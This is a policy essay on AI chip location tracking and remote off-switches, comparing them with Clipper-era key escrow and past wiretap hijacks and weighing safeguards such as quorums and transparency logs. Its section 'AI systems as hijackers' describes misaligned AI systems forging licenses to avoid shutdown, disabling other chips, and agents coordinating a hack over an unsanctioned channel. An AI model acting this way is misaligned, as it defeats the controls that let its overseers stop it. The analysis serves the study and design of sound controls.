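The bill's supporters emphasize that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. If each company keeps its own records, a thief who breaks into one company's systems would learn the locations of only some of the chips. BIS would learn about chips that had failed their checks but would not necessarily have a complete list of the others.

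Nvidia's dominance of the market weakens this protection. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's system measures delays using servers that Nvidia runs. If most of the world's advanced AI chips report to Nvidia, its records could amount to a privately held central registry. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in finding that its customers have followed the rules, so a regulator would need some way to check its results.

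A government registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and approved location in one place. This would make some kinds of cheating much easier to detect. For example, a registry could immediately flag two data centers in different countries that both claimed the same chip, which separate company records might never reveal. BIS could also use the registry to choose chips for random return requests. IAPS thinks combining a registry with ping-based checks would make large-scale deception impractical for almost anyone except a state.

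However, states are also the most likely to want to steal the registry, which, like the FBI's surveillance network, would gather many companies' data in one place. It would show them the owners' names and the precise addresses that ping-based checks can't reveal. An insider with permission to edit the registry could also falsify the records that every check depends on.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but would not require it to. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, because it would help enforce export controls now and could later help verify an international AI treaty. A compulsory record would also be the most complete one for an intruder to steal, and a treaty would give more governments a reason to want access to it.

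## How good is the comparison between wiretaps and AI chips?

Opponents of off-switches and tracking for AI chips often point to the Clipper chip, borrowing an argument that computer security experts developed in the 1990s against government access to encrypted messages. Parts of that argument apply to AI chips at least as strongly, but other parts depend on features that only wiretaps and decryption keys have.

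### The experts' case

*The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* first appeared in 1997. Its eleven authors set aside the details of particular escrow schemes and concluded that all of them would need a path to the unencrypted data that works without the user's knowledge, and a very sensitive key, or collection of keys, that somebody has to protect for years.

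The access path makes the system complex. To answer one request, an escrow agent would have to confirm the police officer's identity, check the court order and its dates, find the right user and data, recover the key, deliver it securely and keep a record. Government rules allowed two hours for this, day or night, and the United States alone had more than 17,000 police agencies that might make such requests.

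A thief who stole a few of the keys might unlock everything a company had encrypted. Splitting each key between two agents helps, but it at least doubles the agents' costs. The police would still need a fast way to rejoin the halves, and a thief could try to steal the rejoined key instead.

Guaranteed police access also requires somebody to keep a key that still works after a call ends. Two phones can normally agree on a key for one call and destroy it afterwards, so that nobody can decrypt the call later. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. If somebody has to keep a working key, whoever steals it can decrypt old calls as well as new ones.

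Abelson and colleagues made the argument again in 2015, this time about smartphones and messaging apps. All eleven of the 1997 authors signed the new paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the first. But by then they had real cases to cite. The largest apart from Vodafone Greece was at Telecom Italia, where insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, politicians and journalists, apparently for money.

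### The best replies

James Comey, then the FBI director, rejected the term "back door" and said he wanted a front door, with clear rules and court orders. David Cameron, then the British prime minister, thought a country should not allow a means of communication that the state can't read even in an extreme case, with a warrant signed by a senior minister. This is a serious point about the drawbacks of having no access, but neither man explained how to keep other people out.

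A better reply starts from what the critics concede. Many companies hold spare keys to their employees' laptops, and Abelson and colleagues accept that this works tolerably well. The 1997 report raises few objections to a business recovering its own keys, because few people are involved and they often know one another. Both papers trace much of the danger to scale, speed and secrecy, so a system with one authority, slow procedures and no need for secrecy might avoid many of the problems.

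Researchers who design chip controls take roughly this approach. Petrie relies on licenses that the owner knows about and that can take days to arrive. Sastry and colleagues cite the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that opens only when several authorized people agree, and suggest a similar rule for starting the riskiest AI training runs.

The nuclear precedent shows that governments will trust a quorum with something extremely dangerous. But a warhead stays in military custody and is locked almost all the time, while an AI chip has to work all day, often in a foreign company's building. Sastry and colleagues call their own enforcement proposals "highly speculative", and they accept that almost any addition to a chip will bring new security risks.

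### China summons Nvidia

Earlier in 2025, Congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted rules that would stop an unlicensed chip from starting up.

On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown, according to TRT World (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control" them, in a statement carried by Fortune (2025).

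The quoted parts of the regulator's statement contain no technical evidence. They also go further than Foster did in the Reuters interview, where he said he hoped to require remote shutdown in the future.

China had other reasons to put pressure on Nvidia. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, points out that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after the Trump administration reversed its ban on H20 exports. A security complaint could give Beijing more leverage in negotiations and push Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

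The worry may also have been sincere, because a buyer can't easily confirm Nvidia's denial. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which supports building the ability to halt AI development, lists as an open question how an international coalition could verify that the controls on its chips contain no backdoors.

China would have reason to object even if no one could steal the keys. If American officials lawfully switched off chips in Shanghai as an enforcement measure, the Chinese owners would call it an attack. Ansari ranks this political objection above any technical one.

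### Nvidia and its critics

In August Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at American policymakers as well as suspicious customers. Nvidia calls built-in off-switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argues that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and that building in an off-switch deliberately creates such a weakness.

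Nvidia's post distinguishes off-switches from features such as "find my phone", which are optional and controlled by the user. It compares an off-switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealership keeps. The Texas dealership had something close to this, and what happened there supports Nvidia's case better than the hypothetical does.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, responded with a list of "myths" and "facts". The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because Nvidia's post is mainly about off-switches and the Act is about location. The group quotes Nvidia's remark that software features under the user's control are not backdoors, and says location software would be such a feature. It would run over the channels Nvidia already uses for attestation, and it could not detect what a chip was computing.

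The weak point in this answer is the claim that the owner would control the software. Some owners are smugglers, and a location check is useful only if they can't change the result. At a minimum, they must not have access to the key that signs the chip's reply.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Nvidia would benefit greatly from that, but it depends on foreign buyers trusting the chips. The CAIS Action Fund notes that chip companies earn money from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. The group wants the bill passed, which gives it a reason to play down the risks.

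Nvidia has since partly departed from its 2025 post by making its location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, though the software is still not an off-switch. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia will also send inspectors.

### What they say about Clipper

Nvidia says researchers found flaws in Clipper that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. This is misleading, because Clipper's access system was in hardware and the published attacks mostly let users hide their own messages from investigators. Nvidia's claim that Clipper created a central weakness is better supported, since the escrowed keys were an obvious target, though no one is known to have stolen them. The hostile public comments support its claim that Clipper undermined users' confidence, but the price of the phones also hurt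 sales.

The CAIS Action Fund lists three differences between Clipper and location checks:

- Clipper needed new hardware, while a location check can arrive as a software update. This is true of the simple version, but the stronger mechanisms that Congress may later allow could need new hardware.
- Clipper gave investigators the content of conversations, while a location check reveals nothing about a chip's work. This is correct and is the most important of the three.
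- Clipper was a secret government program, while companies would run the location checks openly. This is only half right, because the cipher was secret but the government published the standard and asked for comments.

The group adds that companies would notify the government only after confirming a diversion. But the House committee's version of the bill also requires a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

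The experts are not always careful about Clipper either. The 1997 report warns that any key recovery system probably contains weaknesses that let unauthorized people read data, and it cites the failures found in Clipper as an example. Most of those failures instead stopped authorized people from reading data. But they do show that even the NSA could overlook serious flaws in such a system.

Each Clipper chip had its own escrowed key, and the one key that all the chips shared could only identify which chip was making a call. Abelson and colleagues also say that Clipper contained a government master key, which is incorrect. An off-switch that accepted the same signed command on every AI chip would be closer to a master key than anything in Clipper.

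Clipper is therefore a better precedent for people evading a control than for outsiders taking it over. Opponents of off-switches have better examples in Vodafone Greece, Viasat and the cars in Texas.

### Which objections carry over

The experts' point about concentrated targets applies to AI chips at least as strongly as to wiretaps. A hijacked wiretap system usually exposes one phone company's customers, but a single compromised signing key could affect a million chips in dozens of countries.

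The point about complexity applies less directly to AI chips. A chip regulator would deal with a limited number of chip owners rather than 17,000 police agencies, and it could take days to process a routine license. But flaws in an off-switch built into the chip's circuits would be hard or impossible to fix.

Long-lived secret keys are less dangerous when they are used for signing than when they can decrypt data. The 1997 report compares a key recovery agent with a certification authority, an organization that vouches for the identity of people and websites online. A thief who steals the authority's secret key can do serious harm by forging certificates, but one who steals the recovery agent's keys might be able to read everything its customers have encrypted.

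Off-switches use signing keys, and stealing a key does not reveal anyone's data. The regulator can cancel a stolen key and issue another if the chips can accept the new one. Stolen location records are more like wiretap recordings, because no one can take the information back from the thief.

The two cases also differ in secrecy. The 1997 report calls the key owner's vigilance the first line of defense against misuse, and covert access removes that defense. The owner of an AI chip would notice and complain if a license failed to arrive.

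### Why the hijacks give no failure rate

Nobody can calculate from the known cases how likely a hijack is. News reports and investigations cover the systems that failed, and nobody counts the ones that worked, which makes access systems look more dangerous than they are. Some hijacks are also missing, because intruders who never make a mistake like the one in Athens may never be caught, and that makes the systems look safer.

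Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there have been 1,000 wiretap systems, each in use for 20 years, and five known hijacks:

5 ÷ (1,000 × 20) = 1 in 4,000 per system per year

Now suppose there were only 200 systems and that investigators discovered one hijack in ten, so that the true number was 50:

50 ÷ (200 × 20) = 1 in 80 per system per year

The chance that a given system is hijacked over ten years would be about 0.25 percent in the first case and 12 percent in the second, and the public record is compatible with both.

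Even a reliable average would not settle the question for AI chips, because attackers choose their targets. They would be far more interested in the key to the world's AI chips than in a regional phone company's wiretap system, though the key would presumably be much better protected.

One finding in the 2015 paper comes closer to a rate. The NSA examined telephone exchanges built to comply with wiretap requirements and found security problems in every one submitted for testing. Abelson and colleagues do not say how many exchanges were tested or how serious the problems were, and the problems do not show that anyone broke in. But the result suggests that some systems may have escaped hijacking because no capable attacker tried, rather than because they were well built.

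### Silent taps and loud shutdowns

Unlike a wiretap, a mass shutdown is immediately obvious, so the public record of hijacked off-switches is probably more complete than that of hijacked wiretaps. An off-switch also has less lasting value to an attacker, because using it alerts everyone.

This doesn't make the theft of the key any easier to notice. A government could copy the key and save it for the first day of a war, much as the attack on Viasat's modems came on the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Ten years without an attack therefore wouldn't show that the key was safe.

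Some controls could also cause damage without being noticed. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic, because not every threat requires one and it would disrupt other work on the same system. The paper proposes hardware that limits performance gradually. This would make a mistaken or overcautious order less harmful, but an intruder could use the same hardware to slow a competitor's chips by 3 percent for a year, and the competitor might blame its own software.

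### The power chip makers already have

A malicious firmware update could already disable chips that have no off-switch. Abelson and colleagues mention that Stuxnet and Duqu 2, two well-known pieces of malicious software, relied on signing keys issued to legitimate companies, so the danger is real. Nvidia's chips could have no kill switch, as the company states, and still be disabled by a harmful update.

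An off-switch should therefore be judged by how much risk it adds. It may add little if an attacker already controls the firmware. But Nvidia says its customers receive patches with their knowledge and consent, and a careful data center can test an update on a few machines before installing it on the rest. An off-switch has to work on owners who would refuse it, so it removes these protections. It would probably also give a regulator its own keys and staff, which an attacker could target without breaching the chip maker.

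Location software adds less, because it does not need the power to stop anything.

### AI systems as hijackers

Sastry and colleagues warn that "misaligned autonomous AI systems", which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could themselves misuse a remote off-switch. They could use it to disable or manipulate computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and possibly endangering people. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

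An AI system might use the switch to turn off other people's chips, including those running the security software meant to stop it. It could also try to stop anyone from turning off its own chips, for example by forging licenses. The second aim seems more likely, since an AI system needs working chips and has little to gain from a general shutdown.

The wiretap cases offer little guidance on whether an AI off-switch would work when it was needed. A foreign spy's ability to break into a phone network doesn't depend on whether the police need a wiretap at the time. But regulators would most want to use an off-switch against an AI system that was capable and out of control, and such a system would be among the most likely to have already taken over the switch. The switch could therefore fail in the emergency it was built for, even if it had worked in every drill.

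This objection is not decisive. An AI system that could break into a well-guarded regulator could probably do serious harm even if no off-switch existed, and many emergencies would involve less capable systems or human criminals. But anyone estimating the value of an off-switch should assume it will work less often against the most dangerous opponents.

### Weighing the two harms

Sastry and colleagues conclude that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Their condition can be written as an inequality. An off-switch is worth building if:

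q × e × H > h × D + C

- q is the chance each year of an emergency that an off-switch could stop.
- e is the chance that the switch works when someone needs it.
- H is the harm it would then prevent.
- h is the added chance each year of a hijack, beyond the risk from existing firmware updates.
- D is the damage a hijack would do.
- C is the yearly cost of building and running the system.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that q is 0.1 percent, e is 10 percent and H is $10 trillion. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion a year. If h is 0.5 percent and D is $100 billion, the expected damage from hijacks is $500 million a year. The switch is then worth building if it costs less than the remaining $500 million a year. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result:

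| Illustrative assumption | Harm prevented per year | Harm from hijacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| A hijack is four times as likely (2 percent) | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Smugglers and hostile states usually evade the switch (e is 2 percent) | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| In half the cases where the switch would have worked, an AI system disables it first (e is 5 percent) | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
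| Hijackers can only pause chips briefly (D is $20 billion) | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |

With the starting figures, and ignoring costs, the two sides are equal when the chance of a hijack is 1 percent a year. The invented wiretap rates above ran from 0.025 to 1.25 percent. That range includes 1 percent, so real estimates with a similar range would not show which side is greater.

The wiretap record also contains no evidence about q and H, which probably cause most of the disagreement. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of a suitable emergency is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would estimate the benefit at only $100 million and reject the switch.

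Estimates of the benefit often come from people who want the power in question. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years investigators would be able to understand no more than 40 percent of their wiretaps, but Abelson and colleagues report that electronic surveillance became more effective instead. Estimates of the damage deserve the same suspicion when they come from companies that sell the chips.

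Nvidia's post lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the products that use its processors. Most proposals would not cover these products. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and they recommend leaving consumer and non-AI chips alone. A hijack could still do damage beyond AI companies, for example to a hospital that depended on an AI service in a distant data center.

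The calculation is different for location tracking, because a hijacker can't use it to stop chips. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024, but that is the chips' price, not the harm they did. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that smuggling causes $1 billion of harm a year and tracking prevents a fifth of it, or $200 million. If a hijack would do $2 billion of damage and has a 2 percent chance each year, the expected damage is $40 million a year. Tracking would still be worthwhile if a hijack were four times as likely. But if regulators also made chips shut down whenever they failed a location check, a hijack could do the $100 billion of damage assumed for the off-switch. At the same 2 percent chance, the expected damage would be $2 billion a year, ten times the benefit from reduced smuggling.

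## Which safeguards would have stopped the earlier failures?

Whether an off-switch is worth its risks depends partly on how likely a hijack is and how much damage it would do. Engineers can reduce both, and the earlier cases are a rough test of the usual methods.

### Several key holders instead of one

A quorum divides the power to sign commands among several key holders. Under a three-of-five rule, a chip executes a command only if the command has valid signatures from at least three of the five holders. The chip itself has to check the signatures. If an ordinary computer counts the approvals and then signs with a single key, an intruder who controls that computer can sign commands without the holders' approval.

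Suppose an intruder has a 5 percent chance of compromising each holder in a given year, independently of the others. The chances of compromising at least three are:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.113%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.003%
- all five: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The total is about 0.12 percent, or 1 in 860, compared with 5 percent for a single holder.

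The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the key holders would be breached independently. Salt Typhoon breached at least nine American carriers in one campaign, reusing the same router flaws and moving between companies over direct links. Those shared flaws and links matter more here than the number of breaches, which alone proves little because there are many carriers and a patient attacker will get into some of them. Five key holders might also buy the same equipment or hire the same security firm, and an intruder who wanted control of the chips would deliberately go after all five.

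Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that one campaign compromises all five holders, and that each holder's total risk is still 5 percent. The three-of-five rule then fails about 1.06 percent of the time, nine times as often as before. Requiring all five signatures barely helps, because that rule still fails 1 percent of the time. Choosing holders with different equipment, staff and governments would help more.

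A stricter quorum also makes it more likely that nobody can issue licenses. Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when licenses are due, again independently:

| Signatures required | Intruder controls enough holders | Too few holders sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

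An intruder who wanted to block licenses would have to put three holders out of action under the three-of-five rule, but only one under the five-of-five rule.

A second approval would probably have stopped the Texas intruder and perhaps the Stryker attacker. Extra approvals would not have helped Vodafone Greece, because the intruders started taps inside the exchange without submitting a request. Requiring more signatures would not have helped Juniper, because its staff would have signed the software without knowing it had been altered. Salt Typhoon could copy data without anyone's signature.

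### Vaults and key ceremonies

Organizations often keep important signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the key. Petrie recommends certified modules for chip licenses. A module makes the key hard to copy, but an intruder who takes over the computer that sends it requests may still get it to sign false licenses. This is less serious than a stolen key because the owner can disconnect the intruder, although licenses already signed would still work.

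The best-known use of such modules with a quorum is to protect the internet's root zone, the top-level directory of the system that turns names like example.com into numerical addresses. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds the main key. About four times a year, its staff meet volunteers from several countries at one of two secure sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers with credentials, and three of them must take part to activate the module. The group follows a written script while ICANN broadcasts the ceremony. They approve the working keys for about the next three months, so the main key can stay offline between ceremonies.

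Even this well-run system has had trouble assembling its quorum. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days because a safe would not open and a locksmith had to drill into it. That April, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Some entrusted their keys to ICANN's staff and watched remotely while the staff produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three. This kept the system running but temporarily weakened the separation between the staff and the volunteers.

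A chip regulator could hold similar ceremonies for Petrie's 2024 firmware design, because it could prepare those licenses in advance. His 2025 design is harder to combine with an offline key, since each license has to answer a new random number from a security block. With a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses per block each day, the regulator would have to sign:

(1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2) ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 licenses per second

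No committee can approve those individually. The holders could approve a temporary working key at each ceremony, but the blocks would need extra circuits to recognize it, and the working key would have to stay online.

### Records that intruders can't erase

The Athens intruders could switch off the exchange's command log, and Vodafone kept the log for only five days. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that a compromised exchange can't alter the stored records. The intruders might still have stopped the exchange from sending new records, but the resulting gap in the log would have been a warning.

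They also suggest combining call logs with billing records to find suspicious patterns. But different departments own these records, and the security staff may have neither the tools nor the training to analyze them.

With separate logs, American carriers could also have learned more about what Salt Typhoon did inside their wiretap systems. Juniper could have compared a protected record of code changes with the list of approved changes, and might have found the swapped constant sooner. Logs are much less useful against an attack like the one on Stryker, which wiped tens of thousands of devices before anyone could react. They also help only if someone reads them, and a second copy of a wiretap log gives spies another place to steal the list of targets from.

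A transparency log is a public record that anyone can check and that its operator can't secretly rewrite. Web browsers rely on such logs for certificates, the signed files used to verify a website's identity. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has required proof that new certificates from publicly trusted issuers are in public logs. Someone who steals an issuer's key can still forge a certificate, but Chrome will reject it unless the thief also records it in a public log, where the website's real owner can find it.

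The log calculates a short digital fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing any old entry would change the final fingerprint. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes only about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes, because 2^20 is about a million.

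An AI chip could require such a proof with every license or shutdown command, so that anyone who used a stolen key would leave public evidence. A disconnected chip can't verify that the log operator has given it the same log as everyone else, but it could check for signatures from several independent observers. The log might also reveal how much computing each company does, unless it published only fingerprints.

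The published chip designs include little of this so far. Petrie mentions a tamper-resistant log kept by the security blocks themselves, but only as a possible extension.

### Less code and narrower powers

Vodafone could have asked Ericsson for exchange software without the unused wiretap program, which would have made the taps harder but perhaps not impossible. Ericsson would have had to maintain another version of its software and install the missing part later, when Greek law required it. American carriers don't have this choice, because CALEA requires them to have wiretap capability.

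Juniper could have removed the Dual_EC generator, since its firewalls already contained another one. Attackers would then have had no constant to swap, though someone who could edit the source code might have planted a different weakness. The companies in the Texas, Viasat and Stryker cases regularly used the functions that attackers exploited, so removing unused code would not have helped them.

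This safeguard conflicts with the purpose of a remote-disable command for AI chips, which is meant for emergencies and might sit unused for ten years, much as Ericsson's program sat in Vodafone's exchanges. Regulators would use licensing constantly, so they would be more likely to notice faults in it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that researchers should develop tools now so that governments can decide later whether to use them. That is sensible for research, but if companies shipped chips with dormant off-switches, intruders could use the switches before any government decided to.

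Limiting what a system can do also limits what a hijacker can do with it. A device that only reported a car's location would not have stranded anyone in Texas. Nvidia says its tracking software, which runs on the customer's computers, sends out measurements but can't change a chip's settings. The company is also publishing the source code so that customers can inspect it. The software's limits offer protection only as long as nobody replaces it with a more powerful version.

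Limiting what the mechanism can do does not protect wiretap systems, because the harm comes from the reporting. On AI chips, such limits would leave a regulator unable to stop a smuggled chip after finding it. A compromise would be to slow only one capability, such as memory transfers.

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the clause that says the Act does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. The text also directs officials to examine whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the tracking mechanisms could introduce them too. This concern is fair because tracking adds code and keys, but a flaw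 in a program that can only report should do less damage than a flaw in an off-switch.

### Smaller batches and slower shutdowns

Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. Suppose a million chips share one key, and an intruder has a 1 percent chance of stealing it each year. The expected number of chips affected is 1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000 a year. With ten batches of 100,000 chips, each with its own key and the same risk of theft, the expected number is still 10 × 1% × 100,000 = 10,000 a year.

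Ten separate keys make it very unlikely that an intruder could stop all million chips at once, but they don't reduce the average damage, and they raise the chance of losing at least one key to 9.6 percent. The benefit also depends on keeping the keys in different places with different guards, which costs more. If all ten are in one vault, they give little protection against somebody who breaks into it.

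This kind of separation helped Viasat, because the attack reached only one part of its network. Dividing control by region or department could have reduced the damage in Texas and at Stryker. It would not have helped Juniper's customers, because the company put the same altered code into its official releases.

Another way to limit a mass shutdown is to slow it down. If Stryker's system had allowed only 100 wipes an hour, wiping 40,000 laptops would have taken almost 17 days. A company rarely loses 100 laptops in an hour, so the limit would rarely delay a legitimate wipe. But an outside provider would have to enforce the limit, because an attacker with the highest level of access could otherwise switch it off.

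In Texas, the device could have warned drivers a day before disabling a car and let them enter a code to keep driving while they called the dealership. Viasat's modems could have refused large changes for a few hours unless the customer approved them. Wiretap systems can't warn their targets this way, because a suspect who knows about the wiretap will stop talking.

A local override is much less suitable for AI chips, because a smuggler would use it immediately. A delay is also dangerous if regulators are trying to stop an AI system that is attacking other computers. The safeguards that would have best protected the drivers in Texas would therefore weaken an emergency off-switch the most.

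Licenses that last for days provide a delay without an override. So does FlexHEG's three-month update deadline, but Petrie and colleagues want it to be adjustable. An intruder who could change the rules might shorten the deadline to a day and then block the next update. The designers could prevent this by fixing a minimum period in the hardware. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" as a possible basic rule, which could guarantee some uses of a chip whatever happened later.

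### Public designs and outside tests

Blaze found Clipper's short checksum by experimenting with a prototype. If the NSA had published the design and invited attacks before the government approved it, somebody would probably have found the flaw sooner. But NIST said the designers already knew about the weakness and had accepted it, so publishing the design might only have started the debate over that decision earlier.

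An accredited laboratory had approved Juniper's software, so certificates are not a safeguard to rely on. A more open design would have helped more. Juniper could have calculated its constant Q from a published phrase using a published one-way method. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation, and the intruder's Q would have failed the check.

Testing would have done less to stop Salt Typhoon, because the router flaws it used most were already public. Installing the available fixes and changing default passwords would probably have protected carriers more than any of the safeguards discussed here.

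Petrie and colleagues want flexHEG's design to be open source, with a supply chain that all the participating countries can monitor. Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, so Petrie also proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. If 1 percent of the chips contain a hidden change, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is:

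1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

At around $40,000 each, those 300 chips would cost $12 million. If the change affected only one chip in 1,000, perhaps those going to a single customer, inspectors would need about 3,000 chips for the same 95 percent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore better at finding a widespread change than a targeted one.

### Practicing for a stolen key

Prevelakis and Spinellis say a phone company should respond to a break-in by keeping all the data, isolating the affected part of the system and working with the police. Vodafone isolated the software but fell short on the other two. A rehearsed plan might have helped to catch the intruders, though it would not have kept them out. Prevelakis and Spinellis also propose an Interpol team of computer investigators for countries that rarely see such crimes.

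A chip regulator would have to decide in advance who can declare a key stolen, how to make chips reject it, and how honest owners will get licenses in the meantime. It would also be worth practicing the replacement. ICANN planned to replace the DNS root zone's main key for the first time in October 2017 but postponed the change for a year because new data suggested that many computers were not ready to trust the new key. A regulator that had never replaced its key might discover the same problem in the middle of an attack.

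Regularly replacing keys takes work and may disconnect some owners by mistake. It is impossible for chips whose circuits have the only accepted public key built in, so a stolen private key would work on them permanently.

### The safeguards compared

The table gives my estimate of what each safeguard would have done in each case. "Likely" means the safeguard would probably have prevented most of the harm, "partly" means it might have prevented or reduced some of it, and "no" means it would have made little difference. For Clipper, the harm is the government's loss of access. I left out the FBI breach because too little is public about how the intruder got in.

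| Safeguard | Clipper | Vodafone Greece | Salt Typhoon | Juniper | Texas cars | Viasat | Stryker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum for every command | No | No | No | No | Likely | Partly | Partly |
| Logs on a separate system | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Removing unused code | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Report but never disable | No | No | No | No | Likely | Partly | Partly |
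| Separate keys or zones | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Delay or local override | No | No | No | No | Likely | Partly | Partly |
| Public design and testing | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Rehearsed response | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Limits on commands help mainly against shutdowns and logs help mainly against secret access, so an off-switch combined with location tracking would need both safeguards. The only "likely" entries are for Texas, where the intruder had the least skill and access. Against attackers with more skill or access, each safeguard works only if they can't also reach the system that enforces it.

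### Standards for AI chips so far

The most specific rules come from China. The Cyber Security Association of China's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), which Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and others helped to draft, took effect in May 2026. It requires chip makers to:

- provide a way to close debugging ports, the connections engineers use for testing;
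- offer no interface that reaches the chip's internal memory by going around its protections;
- fix serious firmware flaws within six months of their appearing in public databases;
- include a way to restore damaged firmware, which testers check by, for example, cutting the power during an update.

Some of these rules would have helped in other industries. A six-month limit for routers would have covered the 2018 Cisco flaw that Salt Typhoon was still using. Viasat's modems might have recovered by themselves if they had stored a backup that the attacker couldn't erase.

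But the standard contains no rules for off-switches, location checks or the people who authorize them. It wouldn't clearly forbid a signed remote-disable command either, because such a command works through the chip's protections instead of bypassing them. A national committee adopted a similar guide in January 2026, with basic and enhanced levels of security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026).

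American work is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, compares the threats to AI data centers with those to older supercomputers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where widely used security standards are inadequate for AI. At a January 2026 workshop organized by NIST, participants were still asking for unified hardware security standards that would include guidance for AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) reviews existing standards as groundwork for minimum requirements that do not yet exist.

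### Who authorizes a shutdown

Petrie's 2025 paper includes a quorum, secure modules, backups, separate keys for batches, and licenses that last for days. It explicitly leaves out how to decide whether to grant a license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls this mainly a policy question, but suggests that engineers could help by designing systems in which several parties issue licenses together.

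*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the signing key as having the real power. The holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives, a set number of whom must agree. Under the proposal, people make the slow decisions about licenses away from the chip, and the chip enforces limits quickly. The chip can count computations, but it can't judge whether an AI system has harmed somebody.

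Technical safeguards can't settle who should hold the keys. If one government appoints all five holders, the quorum protects against a thief but not against that government. If five governments each appoint one, a three-of-five rule prevents any single government from issuing or blocking licenses alone, but three allies could still cut off the other two. A country that imports chips might want a veto, but that would also let it block licenses for everyone else. Separate keys for each country's chips would limit each veto to that country's own licenses. The veto would still only let a government refuse licenses, though, and wouldn't stop foreign regulators from refusing them too.
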